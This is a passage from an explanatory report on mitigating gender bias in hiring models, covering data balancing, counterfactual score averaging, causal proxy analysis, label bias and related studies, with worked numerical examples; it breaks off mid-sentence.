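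When Baksi and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data by dropping biographies of the more common gender within each occupation, the pre-trained model's bias stayed the same however many they dropped. They then searched BERT's vocabulary for words with representations close to "he" or "she", checked the results by hand, and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the pre-trained model's bias in every occupation. They argue that balancing changes how often each gender appears, but the surrounding words still point to gender.

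The paper's results fit its title only if "downstream mitigation" means deleting proxies. They are also hard to reconcile with its abstract, which states that slight changes to how often terms occur together in the fine-tuning data have a significant effect. For biographies, the paper charts the bias but does not report each model's accuracy, so it is unclear how deleting the 75 words affects accuracy.

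Han and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset. Balancing it by dropping examples within occupations cut the gap from 16.0 to 9.7 points. The results may differ because Han and colleagues kept BERT fixed and trained only a small network on top, while Baksi and colleagues retrained BERT itself. Baksi and colleagues had also already removed the pronouns, and balancing may have less effect on the clues that remained. An employer can't assume that either result will carry over to its own model.

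Engineers can also try to reduce a model's bias before fine-tuning it for a particular task. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested an extra training stage that reduces bias on one task, followed by ordinary fine-tuning on another. Baksi and colleagues cite this work as showing that the benefit can carry over to later tasks. This could suit a vendor that builds many screening models from one language model, though each finished model would still need its own bias check.

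### CVs with equal numbers of men and women

The synthetic CVs in FairCVdb represent equal numbers of men and women, so the experiments on them come closest to testing headcount balancing in hiring. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* reports how many of the true top 500 candidates each model found, separately for men and women.

| Model and training scores | Best men found | Best women found | Gap in points |
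|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unbiased scores | 76.8% | 79.6% | −2.8 |
| BERT, biased scores | 87.6% | 54.8% | 32.8 |
| RoBERTa, unbiased scores | 74.0% | 77.2% | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa, biased scores | 83.6% | 56.0% | 27.6 |

Equal numbers of men and women in the training data did not prevent a large gap when the scores were biased. For BERT trained on biased scores, the gap was −2.0 points after masking gendered words and retraining, and 6.8 points after adversarial training.

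Neither this study nor the one by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys on the same CVs tried per-outcome balancing or independence reweighting. Both methods need distinct outcomes, and FairCVdb gives each CV a score between 0 and 1, so engineers would first have to sort the scores into bands. Reweighting could well help on this dataset, because the men and women are equally qualified and the whole gap comes from the scoring, as at employer A. But it probably wouldn't fully correct the bias, because some of the best women would be in lower bands than they deserve and reweighting doesn't change the bands.

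## When balancing works and when it fails

Balancing narrowed the gender gap in some of these experiments and did nothing in others. This is partly because gender and outcome can be correlated in the training data for different reasons, and balancing works well for only some of them. Several research teams have worked out conditions under which balancing succeeds, but hiring data often doesn't meet them.

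### How much gender adds to a score

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how far gender shifts a model's predictions after training on unbalanced data. It divides a text into job content, such as duties and skills, and gender signals, such as names and pronouns. It assumes that gender is unrelated to job content among people with the same outcome. In hiring, this means that job content is similar for hired men and hired women, and for rejected men and rejected women.

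Job content and gender are then separate pieces of evidence about the outcome, and under Bayes' rule each piece multiplies the odds. A gender's multiplier is its share of the hired applicants divided by its share of the rejected ones. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

model's log-odds = ideal log-odds + λ(gender)

λ(gender) = ln [P(gender | hired) / P(gender | rejected)]

The ideal log-odds are those of the best model that uses job content alone. λ has one value for all women and another for all men, regardless of skill.

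At employers A and B, women were 40 of the 360 people hired (11%) and 160 of the 640 rejected (25%). The women's λ is therefore ln(0.111 / 0.25) = −0.81, which multiplies a woman's odds by 0.44. The men's λ is 0.17, which multiplies a man's odds by 1.19.

| | Women among the hired | Women among the rejected | Women's λ | Men's λ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 11% | 25% | −0.81 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
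| Headcount | 33% | 57% | −0.54 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Per-outcome | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independence | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Headcount balancing leaves the difference between men's and women's hiring rates in the training data unchanged, so the model still ranks a woman below a man with the same job-relevant qualifications. Per-outcome balancing and independence reweighting remove both the difference in hiring rates and the ranking gap, because women then make up the same share of hired candidates as of rejected ones.

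Because hires are rare, engineers often reweight the data so that hired and rejected applicants have equal total weight, without considering gender. This can make the data less balanced by gender. Suppose a file has 100 hired applicants, all men, and 300 rejected ones, of whom 100 are men and 200 are women. It contains equal numbers of men and women, but after this reweighting, men have two thirds of the total weight.

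Neither employer meets the assumption the formula depends on if the label is "was hired". At employer A, 38% of the rejected women were qualified, compared with 17% of the rejected men. At employer B, the figures were 6% and 17%. The same weights therefore corrected too little at A and made an unnecessary correction at B.

An employer can check for this problem without labels by swapping the gender signals in its applications and recording how far the model's log-odds move. Matton and colleagues use the average movement to measure how strongly a model relies on gender. If the formula holds, the log-odds should move by about the same amount for every application, which would be 0.98 here. If the model had learned employer A's data exactly, they would move by 1.79 for qualified applicants, and if it had learned employer B's, they would not move at all.

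### A test with the gender link reversed

Matton and colleagues tested balancing on biographies of attorneys and paralegals from "Bias in Bios". They first removed the words "attorney", "lawyer" and "paralegal", which would have made the task trivial. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. In the main test set, the link between gender and occupation was reversed.

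They fine-tuned each of six open language models, from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, in two ways. One taught the model to predict the whole text and the answer, and the other taught it to predict only the answer. The table lists, in that order, each method's average AUROC for telling attorneys from paralegals.

| Method | Link reversed | No link | Same link as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
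| Ordinary training | 0.271, 0.378 | 0.747, 0.793 | 0.988, 0.992 |
| Balanced training | 0.938, 0.945 | 0.949, 0.950 | 0.958, 0.956 |
| Ordinary training, scores averaged over gender-swapped versions | 0.913, 0.945 | 0.913, 0.945 | 0.912, 0.945 |

The ordinary models did worse than guessing on the reversed test because they relied on gender, whose link to the outcome had been flipped. They scored best on data resembling the training set. An employer that tests a screening model on applications held back from its own past records is using such data, and could wrongly conclude that balancing has damaged the model.

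A 95% link is extreme. With a 75% link, ordinary training scored 0.878 and 0.837 on the reversed test, while balanced training scored 0.942 and 0.947.

The method in the last row of the table involved no retraining. For each biography, another language model wrote a man's version and a woman's version, and the researchers averaged the hiring model's predictions for the two. Suppose an applicant to employer A or B has an ideal probability of 50%. With the λ values above, the model would give 31% to the woman's version and 54% to the man's, an average of 42%. Everyone with the same job content gets the same average, and better job content always raises it. Matton and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the averaged scores rank people exactly as the ideal model would.

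The averages are still inaccurate as probabilities. Their calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates, was 0.18 and 0.15, against 0.07 and 0.08 with balanced training. This matters little to an employer that interviews the top 20 applicants, but more to one that rejects everyone below a fixed score. This method could suit an employer that buys a screening model and can't retrain it. Averaging helped less with models that hadn't been fine-tuned for the task, raising AUROC on the reversed test from 0.762 to 0.792.

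The experiment's conditions favoured both methods. In the reversed test set, at least 228 of the 291 biographies in each occupation were gender-swapped, so most of the gender information that the researchers reversed was in names, pronouns and other obvious signals. The editing model changes these same signals at the averaging stage. Writing style would be harder to swap. The balanced training set also relied on rewriting, because the original training data has only 173 male paralegals.

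### Four reasons for a link between gender and outcome

Matton and colleagues studied one way data can arise. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, compared four, using artificial tasks in which they knew what caused what. In each task, they added a marker to stand in for gender in hiring and linked it to the label. They then balanced the data so that the marker and label were unrelated, as independence reweighting aims to do, and tested the model on data without the link.

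| Task and training | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy without the link | Accuracy for the worst-served group, without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental link, unbalanced | 94% | 72% | 38% |
| Accidental link, balanced | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Content causes the label, marker not balanced | 66% | 56% | 9% |
| Content causes the label, balanced | 57% | 58% | 40% |
| Second linked factor, balanced | 77% | 65% | 56% |
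| Mixed feature, balanced | 90% | 67% | 0% |

In the diagrams below, an arrow means "affects" and dots mark the unwanted link.

Balancing succeeds when the link is an accident:

job content ← performance ⋯ gender → gender signals

In Schrouff and colleagues' version, a model classified handwritten digits as below 5 or not, and the colour of a band of noise at the top of the picture, red or blue, usually matched the answer. After balancing, the researchers could no longer recover the colour from the model's internal representation. In hiring, suppose a firm takes the records of its best engineers from an old, mostly male office and those of its weaker engineers from a newer, mixed one. Men then look like better engineers only because of how the firm assembled the data. Balancing removes this link between gender and performance without changing the relation between skill and performance.

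The result is different when the label is a decision that someone made after reading the content:

job content → decision ⋯ gender → gender signals

The task here was to predict whether shoppers had found an Amazon review helpful. Balancing made the model fairer, but it was 57% accurate on data like the training set, compared with 66% for a model trained without balancing the marker. Part of that gap arose because the unbalanced model could use the marker as a shortcut. The balanced model did slightly better once the marker was no longer linked to helpfulness. But Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing can also distort this kind of data, so that even a perfectly trained model would be less accurate than it could be.

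Balancing distorts Employer A's data because its recruiters read applications and then decided. Gender and skill were unrelated among its applicants. Independence reweighting removes the link between gender and hiring by giving hired women more weight and rejected women less, but this creates a link between gender and skill. Qualified people now make up 60% of the women's weight but 47% of the men's.

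Balancing can also miss a second factor that goes with both gender and the outcome:

performance ⋯ career break ⋯ gender

Suppose a balanced dataset contains 100 men and 100 women, with 50 of each hired. Five of the hired men, 10 of the rejected men, 20 of the hired women and 40 of the rejected women had taken a career break, and the breaks had nothing to do with ability. The hire rate is 33% for people with a break and 60% for everyone else. A blind model that learns these rates will give women an average score of 44% and men 56%, because 60% of the women and only 15% of the men had taken a break.

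Schrouff and colleagues created this problem by adding a green cross to the left or right of each digit. Balancing the colours weakened the correlation between cross and colour from −0.60 to −0.16 but did not eliminate it, and the model relied on the cross. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their balanced photographs, using unlabelled children as the example, and Schrouff and colleagues report that later research confirmed it. They suggest controlling for all the known factors together, which requires someone to have recorded them.

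The worst failure came from a feature that mixes the outcome with gender:

performance → feature ← gender

Suppose every good applicant mentions leadership on their CV, and so does every weak man, but no weak woman does. A balanced dataset has 100 good men, 100 weak men, 100 good women and 100 weak women. Of the 300 people who mention leadership, 200 are good, so the model gives each of them a score of two thirds. The 100 weak women get zero. Men average 0.67 and women 0.33, although half of each group is good. Good women score the same as good men, so the whole gap comes from weak men getting the same score as good ones. Deleting names and pronouns would not help, because the word "leadership" does help predict skill.

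### When the two remedies interfere

Balancing often leaves a gap, so an employer might add a penalty that discourages the model from using gender. Schrouff and colleagues found that this can help, do nothing or make things worse, depending on what causes the link between gender and hiring outcomes in the data.

At employer A, a score based only on qualifications would have the same average for men and women in the original data, because half of each group is qualified. Penalizing a difference between the two averages would therefore discourage the model from using gender without affecting such a score. After balancing, the same score would average 60% for women and 47% for men, so the penalty would now discourage the model from using qualifications.

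The Amazon reviews gave the same result. With a strong enough penalty and the original data, the model's accuracy stayed steady as the researchers varied the link between marker and label. With balanced data, moderate penalties made accuracy less steady, and accuracy was generally lower than with the original data at the same penalty strength. Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the penalty without balancing for this kind of task.

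The other three tasks used a penalty that compares groups only among examples with the same label. The penalty made little difference when the link was accidental, since balancing had already worked. It greatly improved accuracy for the worst-served group when a feature mixed the label and the marker. With a second linked factor, it reduced that group's accuracy to the level of guessing, apparently because the model relied entirely on the second factor.

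Combining the remedies helped in Han and colleagues' tests on biographies. This is consistent with the earlier findings, because a person's occupation shapes what their biography contains. Past hiring decisions are more like the Amazon reviews, because the résumé influences the decision. Later job performance is harder to classify, because a degree can be both a sign of ability and a cause of it.

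Engineers who don't know the cause of a bias can learn something about it from how the model responds to each remedy. Schrouff and colleagues tried this with a model that had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where most of the blond people were women. Balancing raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 31% to 67%. Starting from a model already trained on other images raised it to 73% but barely changed the gender gap, so a poor internal representation was probably not the main problem. Training on the original data with a penalty brought the gap close to zero, so an employer that looked only at the gap would have chosen it, but it cut the worst-served group's accuracy to 15%. Schrouff and colleagues concluded that a second factor was probably involved.

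### Missing and mislabelled women

Label bias is a separate problem, because a model trained on balanced data can still learn wrong labels. Blum and Stangl analysed, in theory, data in which successful women may be missing, mislabelled as unsuccessful, or both. They examined which remedies would produce the model that is most accurate on correct labels. The table shows which remedies can do this, given enough data.

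| Remedy | Successful women missing | Successful women mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require equal selection rates among people labelled successful (equal opportunity) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Also require equal selection rates among people labelled unsuccessful (equalized odds) | Yes | No | No |
| Reweight until women's success rate matches men's | Yes | Yes | No |
| Require equal selection rates overall | No | No | No |

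The equal opportunity rule works because it ties the women's results to the men's. A model trained on biased labels may fit the data best by rejecting all women. Under the rule, it would then have to reject all the successful men too, which would be a costly mistake when men are most of the data. One of the two conditions for success is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

Here r is women's share of applicants and η is the error rate of the best possible model. β₁ and β₀ are the shares of successful and unsuccessful women who remain in the file, and ν is the share of the remaining successful women who are mislabelled. The other condition is similar and prevents the model from accepting everyone. If r = 0.2, η = 0.2, half the successful women are missing and half of those remaining are mislabelled, the left side is 0.44, so the condition holds easily. Blum and Stangl show that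 if women are at most a quarter of applicants and η is below a third, both conditions hold however severe the bias.

Reweighting can fail when missing records and wrong labels cancel out in the totals. Suppose 240 women applied, of whom 60 would do well, and a quarter of the men would do well too. The training data is missing 120 of the 180 unsuccessful women, and half of the 60 successful ones are wrongly labelled unsuccessful. It therefore contains 120 women, 30 of them labelled successful. That is a quarter, the same as for men, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the women who would do well still have the wrong label. If slightly more than half did, rejecting all of them would fit the data best.

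These results concern yes-or-no decisions, but most screening models rank people. At employer A, only 40% of qualified women were hired, so a model that could identify gender would match past decisions most accurately by rejecting all qualified women. After independence reweighting, their hiring rate in the data is 60% and the model would accept them, which is success in Blum and Stangl's terms. But the rate for qualified men is 77%, so a ranked shortlist would still put the men first.

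All of this assumes that the same share of men and women would do well, that the best model makes equally many mistakes about each, and that the missing and mislabelled women are a random selection of the successful ones. The first assumption is false for Employer B's applicant pool. The last may be false if, for example, recruiters undervalue women with children more than other women.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They extended the result to more realistic data, if the model can decline to decide uncertain cases. They also found conditions under which requiring equal selection rates overall recovers the best model, so that remedy is more promising than the table suggests. If the same bias acts repeatedly, as it might when each year's model learns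 from the last one's choices, the equal opportunity rule can undo only a limited number of rounds. They warn that these simple models of bias cannot accurately represent biases that complex social processes have built up over time.

The theory also assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated training data that was missing successful members of a minority. They used a simple model, a minority of 20% and very noisy labels, and required equalized odds. The model agreed with the best possible one on 84% of decisions when trained on 300 examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, a model without any fairness rule did better if no more than a fifth of the successful minority members were missing. When the two groups' true success rates differed, equalized odds failed to recover the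 best model even with 30,000 examples. An employer with cleaner labels would probably need less data, but 1,000 old applications seem too few to rely on the theory.

Hiding gender can limit the harm from biased labels. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a test on medical images in which researchers mislabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one group. Accuracy fell significantly only where a model could easily tell the groups apart (an AUROC of at least 0.9). Otherwise, correct labels from the other group mostly compensated for the wrong ones. This agrees with Islev and colleagues' formula, in which biased labels do more harm the more an application reveals about gender. The 0.9 figure may not apply to CVs.

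### Conditions an employer can check

The labels are the first thing to check, because most other checks use them and would give misleading results if the labels were wrong.

| Condition for balancing to work | How to check it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Labels are equally reliable for men and women | Give rejected men and women a work-sample test and have markers score it without knowing their gender | Collect better labels, since balancing may correct too little |
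| Men and women with the same outcome have similar job content | Compare test scores and experience of hired men with hired women, and of rejected men with rejected women | Expect balancing to correct too much or too little |
| The model responds to gender in the same way for everyone | Swap gender signals and see whether the log-odds move by a similar amount for strong and weak applicants | Look for the groups that move most and check their labels |
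| No other factor goes with both gender and the outcome | After balancing, list the features that still differ between men and women and also predict the outcome | Balance on those features too, or remove them if they don't bear on the job |
| Features mean the same thing for men and women | Test whether each important feature predicts the outcome equally well within each gender | Replace the feature with a direct measure of the skill |
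| There are enough women with each outcome | Count the hired women, and repeat the training on random halves of the data to see whether the results hold | Collect more data before relying on the weights |

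## Scoring on job-relevant factors

An employer can also try to score every applicant only on job-relevant factors, without balancing its data. It first has to decide what those factors are, and many useful ones also reveal gender. Removing every factor that reveals gender would leave very little. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), an article about software that predicts whether defendants will miss court or reoffend, quotes a research director at Philadelphia's probation department as saying "you couldn't use anything" if everything correlated with race were removed.

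### Deciding which factors may count

Scoring on job-relevant factors usually starts with a job analysis, a study of what people in the job do. An analyst watches employees, interviews them and their managers, lists the tasks and works out which skills each task needs. For payroll clerks, the list might include accuracy with figures, knowledge of tax rules and the patience to explain a payslip. A feature with no connection to any task, such as the verbs that Amazon's tool favoured, stays out of the model even if it predicted past hiring well.

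The employer then needs evidence that each remaining factor predicts performance, and few employers have enough staff in one job to get it. An employer would need about 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between a factor and performance, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.1. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data from the Fortune 500 firm they studied. Current staff also vary less on these factors than applicants do, because the employer chose them partly for those factors, so a factor can look less predictive among staff than it would among all applicants. Small employers will often have to rely on the job analysis or pool their data with other firms.

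A factor can pass both checks and still hide bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes two opposite mistakes. Omitted-variable bias arises when a comparison leaves out a relevant factor that differs between groups, which can make a fair decision look unfair. Included-variable bias arises when the comparison adjusts for a stand-in for the group, which can hide unfair treatment. For example, if an employer compared only men and women who had led a team, and its managers had mostly given those posts to men, the comparison would leave out the women they passed over.

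### Proxies and resolving variables

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, formalize this decision. They draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and look for the routes by which gender could affect a score. People then have to label some of the features along those routes as resolving variables or proxies. A resolving variable is one that gender influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory, such as the applicant's choice of department in the Berkeley admissions case. A proxy is a feature that gender influences and that people think should not affect the prediction.

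How to treat the rest of the graph depends on the default. In Kilbertus and colleagues' terms, a skeptic considers every route from gender to the score a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable, while someone with the benevolent viewpoint accepts every route unless it passes through a proxy. At a vendor with thousands of features, such as HireVue, a skeptic would have to justify each feature that gender affects, while a benevolent engineer would only have to deal with the features somebody had objected to. The skeptic's default seems safer in hiring, since nobody notices every proxy, but it is only workable with a short list of features.

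Kilbertus and colleagues proved that statistics about gender, features, labels and scores can't in general show whether a model discriminates in this sense, because different causes can produce identical data. Suppose that people who have led a team get better performance ratings, and that more men than women have led one. At one firm, leading a team might teach useful skills. At another, managers might give both the posts and the good ratings to people they like, who are mostly men. The two firms' data could match exactly, so only someone who knew the firms could tell which explanation applied to each.

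Dropping a proxy isn't enough if it has already affected other features. A career gap, for example, reduces years of experience. Kilbertus and colleagues give a linear correction, which for this example is

experience = α × gender + β × gap years + other causes

score = a × gap years + b × experience

The gap has no overall effect on the score when a = −b × β. If every year away removes one year of experience, β is −1 and a equals b, so the score adds the gap years back to experience. Two people who started work ten years ago would then get the same score, even if one had spent three of those years caring for a child. The model can cancel the gap's effect only if the gap is one of its inputs. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) adds that the skeptic's version generally needs gender as an input too, because without it the correction would also remove differences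 that people accepted as legitimate.

An employer that thinks experience makes people better at the job will find this correction strange, because it credits candidates with three years of work they never did. That employer would call experience a resolving variable and not correct for it. The formula can implement either decision, but it provides no basis for choosing between them.

### Career gaps as the contested case

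Fabris and colleagues report that gaps in formal employment often reduce a person's chance of getting a job, and that this systematically disadvantages women because they do more of the caregiving. People disagree about whether a screening model should count these gaps.

The case for counting career gaps is that skills go out of date. Someone away for five years may have missed changes in software, tax law or clinical practice, and the employer will have to pay for retraining. A gap is also a fact, unlike a recruiter's impression from an interview. Applicants who kept working, many of them women, could reasonably object if their extra experience were ignored.

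Most reasons for an employment gap, however, have nothing to do with ability. If the model already counts years of experience, a separate penalty for the gap can punish the same absence twice. Fabris and colleagues list work gaps among choices that seem individual but follow wider patterns, and warn that calling them individual choices doesn't make them reasonable grounds for discrimination. The penalty can also reinforce itself, because a person whom employers reject over a gap will soon have a longer one. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on how discrimination can become a self-fulfilling prophecy when factors that predict outcomes well, such as a poor credit rating, result from unequal treatment.

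*They want “statistical proof”* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, discusses an opinion column arguing that applicants should be able to sue over hiring platforms that check for employment gaps. The employer would then have to provide statistical proof from audits that its platform doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The blogger thought that asking for "proof" would cause trouble, which is fair, because the samples are usually too small to prove anything. Asking for evidence is more reasonable. Proxy discrimination can also disadvantage men. In a law journal article, Fagan (2025) gives the example of a promotion model that ignores sex but penalises employees who take more paternity leave.

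An employer can avoid much of the argument over employment gaps by directly measuring what a gap is supposed to indicate. It can record years of experience and when the applicant last used a skill, or give a short test of current knowledge. If people with gaps still perform worse on the job than others with the same experience and test results, there is a case for counting the gap. Otherwise, the gap is a proxy for what the employer has already measured, and the employer can leave it out of the model.

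### Taking gender's effect out of the other features

Once an employer has chosen its factors, it still has to stop them from acting as stand-ins for gender during training. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) suggest that lawmakers could require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables. Pope and Sydnor (2011) had already proposed a way to do this in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*.

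Their method includes gender in the training data. The gender variable can then capture any effect of gender, so the other features don't absorb it. When scoring new applicants, the employer enters the average gender value for everyone. Gender then can't change anyone's position in the ranking, and the scoring system doesn't need each applicant's gender.

In an invented example, the past applicants are 500 women and 500 men, and 300 of the women (60%) and 100 of the men (20%) have a career gap. Gaps don't affect performance, and the men and women are equally good. Fair scores would average 10 for both groups, but the reviewers took one point off every woman's score.

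A blind linear model has only the gap as input. Women make up 75% of the 400 people with a gap and 33% of the 600 without one, so the reviewers' scores average 9.25 for people with a gap and 9.67 for the others. The model therefore learns to subtract 0.42 points for a gap. This penalty is the same for men and women, but it affects more women because more of them have a gap.

| Model | Score without a gap | Score with a gap | Men's average | Women's average |
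|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Blind | 9.67 | 9.25 | 9.58 | 9.42 |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

When the training data includes gender, the model can compare women who have gaps with women who don't, and likewise for men. Neither comparison shows a difference, so the model gives gaps a weight of zero and puts the whole one-point penalty on gender. Entering 0.5 as everyone's gender value (0 for a man, 1 for a woman) takes half a point off every score, which doesn't affect the ranking. The 0.17-point difference between men and women disappears. Balancing the numbers of men and women would have changed nothing, because they were equal from the start.

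The general formula is the standard one for omitted-variable bias:

weight in blind model = true weight + (effect of gender × how strongly the feature indicates gender)

In the example, this is 0 + (−1 × 0.42). *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) shows the same thing with invented salaries that depended on education and ethnicity. A regression that included both recovered the exact rule behind the salaries, but leaving out ethnicity distorted the weight on education.

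Deleting the career gap would have worked just as well here, because gaps didn't affect performance. The method is more useful when a feature is partly relevant. If a gap did lower performance by 0.2 points, the blind model would subtract 0.62 points for it, while Pope and Sydnor's method would subtract 0.2. Under their method, women would average 0.08 points less than men, which is the true difference in this example. According to Pope and Sydnor, their method removes proxy effects and keeps accuracy higher than banning contentious variables. They illustrated it with data from a US system for directing unemployed people to job-search help, not from hiring.

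*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* works through a similar calculation for bail, with 50 Black and 50 white hypothetical defendants. A criminal record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk of missing court when the model is trained without race, and 54.1 when race is included. Scoring everyone at the same average value for race then narrows the gap in average predicted risk between Black and white defendants from 35 points to 27. The remaining gap exists because more of the Black defendants have a criminal record, and the article notes that discriminatory policing may be a reason for that.

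The main objection to the method concerns that remainder. Pope and Sydnor sort variables into three groups: socially acceptable, socially unacceptable and contentious. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* cites critics who say that people will dispute this sorting, because many variables that seem acceptable are closely related to race. The article treats every variable correlated with race as a possible proxy, to avoid deciding case by case.

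### When recruiters penalised the gap itself

The method removes only the bias that training can attribute to gender. Recruiters may instead have disliked career gaps, or disliked them only in women. The next table shows how many points women's average score falls below men's under three kinds of bias, applied to the same 1,000 applicants.

| What the recruiters did | Blind model | Pope and Sydnor's method | Trained on men only |
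|---|---|---|---|
| Took a point off every woman | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Took a point off everyone with a gap | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Took a point off women with a gap | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |

When the recruiters penalised everyone with a gap, men and women with the same career got the same score in the training data. The model therefore gives gender a weight of zero and keeps the full one-point penalty for a gap, so the averaging changes nothing. Women still lose more points on average because more of them have gaps. Adjusting for gender can't fix this, because the labels are wrong about the gap. The employer has to decide that gaps shouldn't count, or find labels that the recruiters didn't influence.

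If the recruiters penalised gaps only in women, the linear model splits the effect between the two variables. It takes 0.6 points off anyone with a gap, including men, whom the recruiters never penalised. Engineers can do a little better if they let the gap's weight differ by gender, score each applicant once as a man and once as a woman, and average the two scores. Women would then be 0.20 points behind men.

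The last column follows a proposal in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* to train on white defendants only and apply the result to everyone. The hiring equivalent is to train only on men, which works in two of the three cases if the recruiters judged men fairly. But this discards all the data on women, so it can't reliably estimate the weight of a feature that hardly any man has, such as attendance at a women's college.

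The method can also remove a real difference between men and women. If women tend to have a job-relevant skill that isn't among the features, the model will give women a positive weight, and averaging will discard it. This is probably why Islev and colleagues' model favoured female applicants even with fair labels. It is better to measure the missing skill.

### Blind models that reorder people

Many fairness methods use gender in training to make selection rates more equal, but produce a model that doesn't receive gender as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes. A penalty on group differences, like the one HireVue prefers, is one of them if the finished model doesn't receive gender. Balancing the training data is another when its purpose is to equalise selection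 rates. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model can favour women only by favouring people whose data resembles women's.

Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hiring dataset of 2,000 people. The employer hired purely on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. They applied a published method that limits the difference in selection rates between men and women. It nearly equalised hiring, but by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, and several long-haired men with less experience gained one.

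The researchers found the same pattern, on a smaller scale, in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men's and women's admission rates were almost equal, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejected. They used half the applications for testing. The blind method changed 43 of the test applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other details resembled men's. Those details predicted gender only weakly (an AUROC of 0.59), so the method could raise women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's, with no remedy, to at most 77.6%.

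Lipton and colleagues propose using gender openly instead. The employer ranks applicants by predicted performance and sets separate cut-offs for men and women. The researchers proved that this is the most accurate way to reach any given pair of selection rates, because the employer always takes the highest-scoring people of each gender. A gender-blind model with the same rates can match this accuracy only by making the same decisions. In the admissions test, separate cut-offs could make the two rates about equal while reducing accuracy by less than 1%. The employer can also add a rule that no woman loses a place she would otherwise have had.

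Lipton and colleagues grant that no sensible employer would feed hair length into a model, but their admissions data contained only ordinary details such as country of origin and research interests. A more serious objection is that separate cut-offs treat two people with the same score differently because of gender, which Lipton and colleagues acknowledge may itself count as discrimination in some settings. Their proof also measures accuracy against the labels, so if the labels are biased, a rule can score as more accurate partly by reproducing that bias.

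Later work on the example mostly supported it. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) uses it to argue that reducing a measured gap without asking what caused it can do harm, and that such a model could worsen the injustice it was meant to correct once people respond to its incentives. Lipton and colleagues had described one of these incentives, that engineers gain by adding features that predict gender but are irrelevant to the job. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, adds that discarding information about race or sex makes bias harder to detect.

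These problems don't apply to Pope and Sydnor's method, which also produces scores that don't depend on the applicant's gender. Past hiring in the hair-length data depended only on experience, so the method would give hair no weight and would leave men far ahead. The blind method went wrong because it had to equalise selection rates when men and women differed in experience, the only job-relevant factor. An employer that accepts this difference has no reason to use the blind method. One that doesn't would do better to openly change how much experience counts than to let the model use a substitute for gender.

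### Choosing a better label

All these methods learn from the label, and a better label can remove bias that no adjustment to the features would remove. Most employers have several labels to choose from.

| Label | What it records | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed or hired | A recruiter's decision | Repeats any prejudice in past hiring |
| Supervisor's rating | A manager's opinion of the work | Stereotypes, and better ratings for people the manager gets on with |
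| Promotion | A manager's view of potential | Managers may underrate women's potential |
| Time in the job | How long someone stayed | Groups that face harassment may leave sooner |
| Sales or output | Results | Some staff get better clients or shifts |
| Work-sample score | How well someone did a set task | Depends on the task and on who agrees to take the test |

When a hiring model is trained to predict job performance, performance is often measured by a supervisor's rating. Fabris and colleagues describe research in which stereotypes about competence lower the ratings of women and Black employees. These employees may also have few managers from their own group, which puts them at a disadvantage where a good relationship with the manager improves a rating. Fabris and colleagues also warn about training a model to predict how long employees stay. Women and several other groups are more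 likely to experience discrimination and harassment at work, which makes them less satisfied and may make them leave earlier. The model would then give applicants from those groups lower scores because of how the employer treated earlier employees like them.

A work-sample test can supply the labels as well as reveal bias in existing ones. An employer could give the same short task to every applicant in one hiring round and train the model on the results. The task needs careful design. Fabris and colleagues note that psychological tests can produce group differences because they partly measure something other than what they are meant to measure. A long unpaid task would also put off people with little free time, including many with caring duties, and the employer would have no scores for them.

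How engineers treat rejected applicants also matters. Li and colleagues trained only on people who had an interview, and the label was whether the firm later hired them. This avoided the common practice of recording rejected applicants as failures.

### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

A model trained on past interviews knows least about the kinds of people the firm rarely interviewed. If it then chooses the next interviewees, it will keep avoiding them and never learn whether it was wrong. Li and colleagues tested a model that deliberately interviews some of these people in order to learn. Its score is

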